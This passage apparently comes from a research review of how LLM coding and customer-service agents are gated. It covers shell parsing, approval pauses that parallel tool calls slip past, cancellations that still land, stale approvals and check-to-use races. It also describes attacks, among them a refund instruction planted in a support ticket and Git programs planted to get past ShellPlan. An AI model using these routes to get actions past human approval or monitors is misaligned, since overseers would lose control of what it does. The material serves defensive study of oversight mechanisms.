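The theorems are about a model, so Li checked the code for errors with tests and line-by-line reviews. The first audit found 15 root causes of faulty behavior, eight of which affected security. After Li changed the code, the second audit found 18 more, six of which affected security. Several of the security faults involved files that were not what they seemed, such as a second name for a file outside the project folder.

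In the third audit, Li ran 43 new security tests on the final version. Of these, 21 would have had a prohibited effect in Bash, and none broke ShellPlan's guarantees. The trend is encouraging, but 21 is a small number given that the two earlier rounds each found serious faults.

The final version still has known exceptions. If the policy allows writing to the project folder, ShellPlan is supposed to protect Git's internal files, because changing them can make Git run an attacker's program later. But if someone sets up a Git folder in an unusual way, ShellPlan can fail to recognize it, and commands can then change its files. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only folders that ShellPlan recognizes. In a follow-up test with 52 commands, Bash ran programs planted this way 20 times, while other checks kept ShellPlan from running any. ShellPlan's output also differs from Bash's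 in two known ways, including the mismatch over input.

Li also tested a check-to-use race. While ShellPlan tried to write a file, another program kept replacing the destination folder with a link to a place outside the project. In 1,000 attempts, ShellPlan wrote nothing outside the project folder. But only 83 attempts wrote the file correctly, and 741 ended in unhandled errors because the folder disappeared during a check. The check designed to catch the replacement at the last moment accounted for just 15 refusals. The test therefore shows that ShellPlan failed safely under these conditions, but it is weaker evidence of how well that check works.

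Finally, Li installed ShellPlan in one of the eight agents without modifying the agent's own program. ShellPlan blocked all five attacks that had succeeded against the agent's built-in gate. But when the agent started up, it ran a program chosen by an untrusted project before the model had proposed anything. This action never reached a gate, so Li had to block it separately.

### Typed actions can also have two readings

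A gate can also avoid the shell's ambiguity by checking typed actions instead of parsing shell text. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that receives an operation, its targets and the identity of the program. A separate component translates commands into this form and reports any construct it cannot interpret. Agents can also submit typed actions directly. In a test with 65 commands, 25 had prohibited effects without the gate and none did with it, and the gate blocked no harmless commands.

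Typed actions did not remove parser differentials entirely. The two components that produced the actions assigned different roles to one field, so the gate could give opposite decisions on the same request, depending on how it arrived. A set of 313 test cases had not revealed this. Jing found it with smaller tests that expressed the same action in different ways and required the same decision each time.

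Permissions can be misread as well as commands. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, presents a system in which developers write an agent's permissions once, and a compiler translates them into the formats of seven coding tools. Madatha argues that the translation preserves the permissions, on the assumption of faithful encoding. For every definition D that passes the compiler's checks and every target tool T,

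permissions T reads from the translated file = permissions written in D

Suppose a developer allows an agent to write only in a folder called "docs". If one tool treats this as "any folder whose name starts with docs", the assumption is false for that tool, even if the compiler worked as its developers intended.

The available tests do not settle whether the assumption holds. All 237 definitions in the project's collection compiled into all seven formats without format errors, but a tool can still interpret a valid file differently from the original definition. A direct test would load each translated file in its tool and compare the result with the original, much as Cedar's developers print policies and read them back. Madatha estimates that this would take a day for one tool, but left it for later work.

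Even if permissions were encoded faithfully, a tool might not enforce them. Madatha explicitly does not assume that tools do, and reports that four of the seven do little or nothing to enforce permissions while the agent is running.

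## Do approvals and cancellations hold while other actions run?

Suppose the airline's gate reads every request correctly and holds refunds until a supervisor approves them. In one turn, the agent proposes refunding a customer $400 and cancelling the same customer's return flight. If the scaffold cancels the flight while the supervisor is deciding, and the supervisor then rejects the refund, the customer loses both the flight and the money.

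Most developers build scaffolds on a framework, a library that supplies the agent's loop and features for approval, cancellation and timeouts. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan tested these features in six open-source frameworks.

The tests checked four expectations, which match SoundGate's four properties. No gated action should take effect during a pause for approval. A rejected action should never take effect, and an approved action should take effect at most once. Nothing more from a run should take effect after the framework reports a cancellation or timeout.

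The first expectation could mean either that the refund waits for the supervisor or that every consequential action in the run waits. How serious Khan's results are depends largely on which of these a developer expects.

### Tests without a language model

Khan's probes are small scripted programs that use the real frameworks but no language model. Each one starts a workflow, triggers a pause, cancellation or deadline, and has its tools write to a log when they act. The probe then compares the log with what the framework reported to the calling program. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, each step is normally a model's turn, so the probe supplies a prewritten one. Every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

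| Framework | Parallel action ran during the pause | Action repeated on resume | Action landed after cancellation | Action landed after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
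| CrewAI | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes, on worker threads | No, but it reported the timeout late |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no pause to test. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five failures in the first column come from four independent designs.

### How a parallel action gets past the pause

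LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds. All the branches that are ready start together, and the next round begins when they have finished. In the airline example, the failure would happen like this:

1. One branch prepares the refund while a parallel branch prepares the cancellation.
2. The refund branch reaches its approval request and stops.
3. The other branch continues and cancels the flight.
4. The round ends, and LangGraph returns control to the airline's application, which shows the request to the supervisor.
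5. The supervisor rejects the refund, but the flight is already gone.

A faster supervisor would not help, because the flight is cancelled before the approval request appears on the screen. Khan varied the length of the pause from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action ran in all 20 attempts at each of five settings. In another test, the action was a real web request, which reached a local server 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

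To check that this did not depend on a few handmade examples, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. Each had three to eight nodes, one approval request and up to three actions with outside effects.

| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel branch, same round as the approval request | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later round | 0 of 331 |
| After the approval request on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

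LangGraph therefore pauses only after the current round ends. Actions that depended on the approval always waited for it, so a developer can avoid the problem by placing an approval request earlier in the same branch as each consequential action.

### Repeated actions on resume

An approval can also make an earlier action happen twice. Suppose one function charges a cancellation fee and then asks the supervisor to approve a refund. LangGraph stops the function at the request. When the supervisor approves, LangGraph runs the function again from its first line, so the customer pays the fee twice. The function containing the approval request restarted in all 1,000 random workflows.

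LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, clearly documents this behavior and tells developers to put actions after the approval request or make them safe to repeat. The behavior violates Khan's third expectation, but developers who have read the instructions should expect it.

The Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid the repetition by saving completed results with the paused run. LlamaIndex Workflows restores the progress of completed steps, but its "No" in the table applies only to those steps. LlamaIndex warns that a step interrupted midway runs again from the beginning.

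*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) examined how newer versions of several frameworks recover saved runs. LangGraph can save the results of functions that developers mark as tasks, so they don't run again after an approval. But when Khan killed the process, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as complete. CrewAI repeated completed methods after a restore, contrary to its documentation.

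The same study found that one approval can authorize an action several times. If several processes answer the same request at once, each can continue the run before any has recorded the answer as used. In 36 of 40 test configurations, the action ran once for every process that answered. With two processes on separate machines, it ran twice in all ten attempts. This could happen by accident if an airline's website resent a supervisor's click to a second server.

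### Actions that land after a stop

Cancellation fails for a different reason. Python can cancel an asynchronous function that is waiting, but it cannot safely stop a thread. When a tool runs on a worker thread, the framework can report the run as cancelled while the thread carries on and issues the refund. This happened in all five Python frameworks.

Cancellation worked in LangGraph, the Microsoft framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK when tools were purely asynchronous. A developer who rewrites an asynchronous Python tool as a synchronous one may therefore lose reliable cancellation without warning. In LangGraph.js, cancellation failed even with purely asynchronous tools, because JavaScript cannot interrupt a chain of asynchronous operations that has already started.

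The results for timeouts varied more. LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from the surrounding program. Both runs reported a timeout and then completed the action. CrewAI waited for the tool to finish before reporting the timeout. This technically meets the fourth expectation, but the caller waits past the deadline and the action happens anyway. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not allow a timeout on a tool it cannot interrupt. This is probably the best of these approaches, because the developer learns about the problem before the agent runs.

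Falsely reporting that an action has stopped can also cause further mistakes. If the airline's application reports that a refund timed out, an employee may reasonably issue it again.

When a user stops an agent, the scaffold also has to withdraw every open approval request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a case in which the user stops the agent, then clicks "Allow" on a request still on the screen, and the action runs. The paper recommends testing a stop during an open request thirty times, because a race condition may not appear on the first attempt. It also warns that the scaffold may report to the model that the user denied the action when nobody made a decision.

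### How often real models trigger the leak

The probes cannot measure how often an agent would run into these problems, so Khan gave models ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two read-only tools, and counted how often a model called the consequential tool together with a read-only one. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The rate depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o reached 75% on a cleanup task and zero on a transfer task, where Claude reached 34%.

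For a live test, Khan chose three tasks that tended to produce such calls and ran four models 300 times each with LangGraph. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the consequential action took effect during the pause:

| Model | Leaks in 300 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

Every run in which the model made the parallel calls produced a leak. When Khan routed the actions through SoundGate, there were none.

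The workflow had the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. Many developers would instead attach the approval to the consequential tool itself, so that the tool would wait and only the harmless lookup would run during the pause. The 215 leaks show that real models can trigger the failure in a workflow built with separate branches, but they are a poor estimate of how often an agent with approval on its refund tool would issue an unapproved refund.

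The failure also seems rare in ordinary customer service. On retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools. In 71 of them, the model called at least one tool that changes data, but never alongside a lookup. The models usually gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time.

GPT-4o requested a more dangerous combination, two or more changes at once, in nine of its 52 turns that changed data. If only one of those changes requires approval, the others can go ahead while the supervisor is deciding. Claude never requested multiple changes at once. When Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks that each required two separate consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both in the same turn in all 500 runs. Such tasks are fairly common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions to 45 of 115 retail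 tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks make at least two changes.

An attacker can also make parallel calls more likely. Khan put a refund instruction in a support ticket, and GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 of 100 runs. Llama did so in 19, Claude in seven and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. All 121 refunds took effect during the pause in Khan's workflow. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its rate may be a poor guide to the newest models.

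Khan found 13 public bug reports that directly describe related failures outside the laboratory: five about parallel approvals, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. None of the five about parallel approvals describes an action that took effect while somebody was deciding, so the most serious failure has no confirmed case in public use. Khan suggests that operators may not notice when this happens, which is plausible.

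### What Temporal prevents

Developers who worry about repeated actions often recommend a durable-execution engine, which records completed operations so that a workflow can continue after a crash without repeating them. Khan ran the same kinds of tests on Temporal, one of the best-known engines.

Khan tested Temporal by letting a workflow complete an action and wait for approval, shutting down the program running it, and having a new program reconstruct the workflow from its full history. The action happened exactly once because Temporal used the recorded result instead of running the action again.

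A pending approval did not stop parallel actions. One took effect while the workflow's status was "awaiting decision", and the later rejection could not undo it. Actions also took effect after timeouts. Cancellation worked only if the running operation regularly reported back to Temporal, because that is how an operation learns it has been cancelled. An operation that never reported back completed its action after the caller had been told it was cancelled.

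Temporal documents its rules for cancellation and timeouts and never suggests that waiting on one branch pauses the others, so Khan does not claim that it violates its documented guarantees. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* explains that developers can also run LangGraph on Temporal and let Temporal handle durability, but a reliable record of completed actions doesn't make the next action wait.

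### Did the frameworks promise a full pause?

Defenders of the frameworks could reply that an approval was never supposed to stop the whole run. Other frameworks document this openly. Strands Agents has the rule "All tools running concurrently will execute" when one of them asks for input. OpenRouter and Agno both document that tools without an approval requirement run immediately while the others wait. Users often want this, since there is no reason to delay a seat-map lookup while a supervisor considers a refund.

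According to Khan, the documentation of the tested frameworks suggests more than the frameworks deliver. LangChain still says that interrupts "pause graph execution", and its page on them does not warn that other branches in the same round can continue to act. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it". A developer could easily conclude that nothing else in the run will happen while it waits. Further down, the same guide says more precisely that the SDK records an approval request instead of executing the tool.

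Khan also presents the expectation as modest, saying that somebody who requires approval for a refund expects the refund to wait. But the random workflows met this expectation, since all 363 actions behind an approval request waited. The broader pause suggested by words like "the run pauses" failed. The objection is therefore a convincing reply to the charge that approval is simply broken, but a much weaker defense of the documentation, because Strands Agents needed only one sentence to warn its users.

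### Three ways to handle parallel actions

Khan argues that the problem is hard to avoid in any framework where parallel branches can act independently and an approval request stops only its own branch. The supervisor cannot decide until the framework returns control to the application, and a parallel action can finish before then. Either something delays that action or nothing does, which leaves three options:

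- **Run effects in sequence.** The framework's own scheduler holds all consequential actions until the supervisor has decided. This is safe but gives up parallel actions.
- **Accept the leak.** Parallel actions take effect during the pause. This is fast, and it is acceptable if those actions are harmless or easy to reverse.
- **Add an admission point.** Every consequential action must get permission from a separate component before it takes effect. Other work can continue, but the component has to receive every action.

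This is an argument about designs, and Khan did not check it with a proof assistant. None of the tested frameworks uses the first option, but Strands Agents supports it by letting developers pause a whole batch of tool calls before any of them runs. This also delays harmless lookups. The agent supplied with τ-bench goes further and discards every tool call in a turn except the first.

SoundGate is an example of the third option, though a framework could also build such a component itself. SoundGate holds only the actions marked as needing approval, so it doesn't pause the whole run either. In Khan's tests, it held the parallel actions because the wrapper had marked them. If the airline's developer marks only refunds, SoundGate will release the cancellation while the supervisor is still considering the refund, so the developer still has to decide which actions belong together.

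### Changes since July 2026

LangGraph has changed since Khan tested version 1.2.7. According to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.2.20 gave each approval request within a task its own identifier and added an optional strict mode that refuses outdated answers. LangGraph had reached version 1.2.24 by November 20. LangChain has added an option to its approval feature to raise a separate request for each gated tool call, and plans to make this the default in its next major release.

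These changes should make it less likely that an answer reaches the wrong request. They do not force an action to wait if it requires no approval, and neither do any of the LangGraph changes listed for November.

Khan tested version 0.17.7 of the OpenAI Agents SDK. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, now lists version 0.24.0, dated October. OpenAI's guide still describes the pause in the same general terms. To run a probe like Khan's on the installed version, a developer can script one turn with two logged actions, require approval for only one, and check the log before answering the request.

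## Can what was checked change before it is used?

A gate can parse a command correctly and still rely on a check that is out of date by the time the command runs. Programmers have long known this problem from file systems. Suppose a privileged program checks that a user may write to a file called "report" and then opens "report" for writing. Between the two steps, the user replaces "report" with a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. The program follows the link and overwrites a protected system file that the user could not have opened directly.

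Checking a file by name and then using the name again is unsafe, because the name can come to refer to something else in between. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two classic remedies. The program can open the file first and do everything else through that open file, so that a later change to what the name refers to has no effect. Or it can use an atomic operation, which checks and acts in a single step so that nobody can make a change in between.

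### Seconds and minutes instead of microseconds

In the airline example, the check runs at 9:50, the flight leaves at 10:15, and the cancellation runs at 10:40. The gate has established that no flight in RES123 had left by 9:50, but the airline needs this to be true at 10:40. The formula that He and colleagues use requires only that some earlier check returned "true", so the log satisfies it and the proof is still correct.

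An attacker who wants to swap a file between the check and the use usually has very little time. Agents leave much more. Jiang and colleagues put a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds, and a human approval can add minutes or hours. An attacker can schedule a change for a few seconds after the agent reads the data. The change can also be an ordinary event, such as a departure, or come from the agent itself if a parallel branch keeps running during an approval.

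In this example, the status can change only from "not flown" to "already flown", and it does so at departure. A gate could therefore store the departure time with the check and reject a "not flown" result after that time. Prices and approvals rarely have an expiry time like this.

### Careful prompts and fused tools

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, published the first study of these races in agents based on language models. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work, and removed prompt-injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls. They reviewed the reference sequence of calls for each of the remaining 66 tasks by hand, and labeled 56 vulnerable because one call read something that a later call assumed had not changed. The labels show where a race is possible, but not how often one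 would cause harm.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures:

- **Prompt rewriting.** A language model rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **State integrity monitoring.** GPT-4o reads the tools' descriptions and labels risky pairs, and a monitor stops the agent before it completes one. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned itself.
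- **Tool fusing.** Software combines a risky pair into one tool. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. Lilienthal and Hong do not explain why the starting figure is only 12% when 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. They may have counted the runs with their own monitor, since 14% of 55 is also about eight tasks. If so, both percentages would leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

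A model has to receive the result of a check before it can write the next call, and the data can change in that interval however careful the model is. A fused tool runs the check and the action without returning to the model in between, so its protection does not depend on the model following advice. Lilienthal and Hong describe their fused tools as atomic, but the remaining 0.07-second gap means there are still two separate calls, and another program could change the data between them. To close the gap completely, the service that holds the data has to perform the check and the action together.

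### Ten browser agents

A browser agent has the same problem within a single step, because a web page can change while the model decides where to click. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites:

| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link that the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
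| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent decides to buy it, and the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time login code expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that resisted layout changes select an element of the page instead of a position on the screen. This is like a program using a file it has already opened instead of looking it up again by name. If the link disappears, the click usually fails instead of landing on an advertisement. Selecting an element does not protect against price changes, because the "buy" button is still the same element after the price goes up.

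The team timed the changes on the nine test pages to happen while the model was planning. The results show that the agents fail when a page changes at the wrong moment, but they are weaker evidence of how often that happens in normal browsing. An expired code mostly wastes the user's time, which is less serious than an unwanted purchase.

The team then tried two defenses on one of the agents, a sample application from OpenAI. A warning in the prompt to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. The other defense uses the browser's notifications to record changes to the page while the model plans. Just before acting, it checks the record, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. The team ran each of the 14 cases ten times with this defense, and no race succeeded. The defense added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

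If planning takes ten seconds, the defense shortens the gap between the last check and the click by a factor of about 77, to about 0.13 seconds. Harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also interrupt the agent. The defense can detect only changes that reach the page, so if somebody else buys the last seat while the page still shows it as available, the defense will not detect the sale.

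Browsers currently have no general way to freeze a page during a click or to attach a condition to the click. Jiang and colleagues propose adding both features.

### Conditions inside the write

Databases already support conditional actions. There are two common forms:

```
Version check:    cancel RES123 only if its record is still version 17
Condition check:  cancel RES123 only if none of its flights has left
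```

For a version check, the database gives each record a number that goes up with every change. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, using 16 system administration operations, such as restarting a job or granting a user a role. A second program changed the data at the worst possible moment. Some of its changes made the operation unsafe, and others were harmless, such as an update to an audit field.

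| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Operations blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check just before the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Version check inside the write | 0% | 80% |
| Condition check inside the write | 0% | 0% |
| Condition check inside the write, but authorization checked in another service | 9.1% | 0% |

The separate check failed in every trial with a harmful change, so it was no better than no check. In another experiment, where changes arrived at random times, it allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. Rechecking just before the action therefore works well when changes are randomly timed, but offers little protection against someone who can choose when to make them.

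The condition check has the best results in the table, but it works only if developers list the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that their conditions did not mention, and the condition check missed all five. The version check stopped three, because those changes affected the same record. Neither check stopped the other two, where the change was in a different database table. The airline could easily have this problem, because it may update only the flight's record when a flight leaves, and RES123 would still be at version 17.

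Adding the other table to the condition does not always solve this. In one test, a single database command was supposed to delete a stored artifact only if nothing else referred to it, while a second program was adding a reference. PostgreSQL could evaluate the condition using data from before the reference was saved, and in all 100 such trials it deleted an artifact that was still in use. The deletion became safe when both programs had to lock the artifact's record before doing anything else.

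A version check also needs a reliable version number. When the gate used the number the language model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. The models tested were small open models, and in 43.7% of its requests Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had been shown. If a model writes 18 instead of 17, and a harmful change then raises the real version to 18, the check passes. There were no such failures when the software recorded the number itself.

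The information a model receives after a refusal also affects whether it retries the unsafe action. Models retried after 48.2% of refusals when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 1.6% when the message named the failed condition and its current value.

### Approvals that outlive what was approved

State drift can also build up over days or months. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and traces several kinds of flaw to authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever". One is a permission that stays valid after the subtask that needed it has ended. Another can arise with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents discover and call outside tools. An agent's software may check a tool's description when it first connects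 and trust it on every later call, even if the provider has since changed the tool.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about approvals in three products, all with fixes available. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one of these, in the code editor Cursor, a user's approval of an MCP server entry still applied after somebody edited the command in that entry. The other four, all in OpenClaw, involved a rewritten script, a redirected link, a different program under an approved name, and a queued action that ran after the operator had tightened the policy. OpenClaw accounts for 13 of the 17 advisories, so the collection is a poor guide to how common such flaws are in other agents.

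The gate can catch a rewritten script by tying approval to the script's content instead of its name. When the script is approved, the gate stores a fingerprint of its exact bytes, and it checks the script against that fingerprint just before running it. The gate must then run the same bytes it checked, because the file could otherwise change between the check and the run.

In the versions Santos-Grueiro examined, LangChain's approval feature matches decisions to waiting tool calls by their position in a list, while the OpenAI Agents SDK uses the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. LangChain and the OpenHands SDK do not reread the approval or the outside data when the tool runs.

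Even a perfect fingerprint of a script cannot show that a supervisor has withdrawn approval, because the script stays the same. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models using LangChain, on tasks where the approval, or the facts behind it, changed before the action. LangChain carried out all 28 writes that reached the action stage without valid authority. In matching runs, a gate called CommitGate refused all 28.

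In another test, each of the five models proposed two changes to the same support ticket in one turn, and both approvals were for version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8 without any outside edit. LangChain still carried out the second change, although nobody had approved it for version 8.

A gate must also avoid mixing evidence from different approvals. Suppose one supervisor approves a cancellation at version 7 of a booking. The booking changes to version 8, and a second supervisor approves the cancellation and then withdraws that approval. A gate might ask separately whether any approval is still active and whether any approval names the current version. Both answers are yes, but no active approval covers version 8. The difference is in the order of the quantifiers:

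```
Wrong:  for every condition, there is an approval that meets it
Right:  there is one approval that meets every condition
```

Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that a gate built on the second rule never lets an action through without such an approval. The proof assumes that every action passes through the gate and that the check and the write are atomic. It does not cover the Python services that implement the design.

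### Approved memories

Agents with persistent memory can carry approved information from one conversation to the next. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team from the browser study, describes a memory system that trusts only what the user typed or confirmed at a gate. The agent's main model cannot read other stored text, such as old web pages, and instead receives a handle that stands for it. Before that text can be released, the gate displays its exact wording, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another language model decides whether to release it.

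Two theorems describe what this achieves. According to the first, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user approved for that tool. The second compares two runs with the same typed input and random choices but different untrusted text in memory:

same displays and decisions at the gate ⇒ same behavior by the agent

Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays. These proofs, like those by Moon and Varshney, hold for any strategy the model might follow and for runs of any length.

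Lean checked both theorems for a single-user version of the system. Other parts are proved only on paper, including how batches of confirmations fit into a full run, what happens to approvals when a call is aborted, and all the results about memory shared between users.

Lean also did not check that its model matches the semantics in the paper. The team argues that they match, using a table of corresponding results and a list of ten differences, two of which make the Lean version stronger. There is also no proof that the deployed software matches the model. Writing the Lean proofs did lead the team to correct the specification in three places. For example, an approval now creates a fresh copy of the text, because relabeling the original would have exposed an identifier that an attacker could influence.

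PerMIT's stored text cannot change after approval. But an approval specifies only the exact value and the tool, with no limit on time or purpose. If a customer confirms a bank account for refunds in March, the agent may use it again in December, when the account may be closed. It may also combine the account with an amount that the customer approved for a different refund. Neither case would violate the theorems. The paper mentions expiring approvals as a possible extension, but the current proofs do not cover them.

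### When another service holds the facts

All the atomic remedies need one system to control both the condition and the action. If approvals are in one service and bookings in another, the booking system cannot keep an approval valid while it writes. The 9.1% of unsafe writes that Zheng and colleagues measured with a separate authorization service came from approvals withdrawn between the check and the write.

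Santos-Grueiro offers a compromise called a reservation. The approval service issues a permit that covers one exact action, works once and expires after a time τ. The booking system uses up the permit in the same transaction as the write. If each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the action happens at most τ + 2ε after the permit was issued. With a limit of ten seconds and clocks accurate to a millisecond, a permit could still authorize its action up to 10.002 seconds after it was issued, even if the approval had been withdrawn in the meantime.

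A shorter limit reduces this risk but makes more permits expire unused. In cloud tests with 16 workers changing different records, about 96% of actions finished within a 100-millisecond limit. When all the workers shared one client program on a desktop computer, almost none did, because the client took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a permit.

Some outside services accept only a plain command, with no version number or condition. If a partner airline's "cancel" command works this way, the gate can check again immediately before sending it, but the state can still change before the command arrives. *Sovereign Execution Broker* proposes comparing the live state with the earlier evidence before an approved action runs, which has the same limit if the target can change after the comparison. SOTERIA's check of a tool's result might reveal a mistaken cancellation, but only after it has happened.

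The airline in τ²-Bench could fix this by having its booking system enforce the cancellation rule itself. But even checking the rule and cancelling the booking in one atomic operation would not help if the database recorded departures late.
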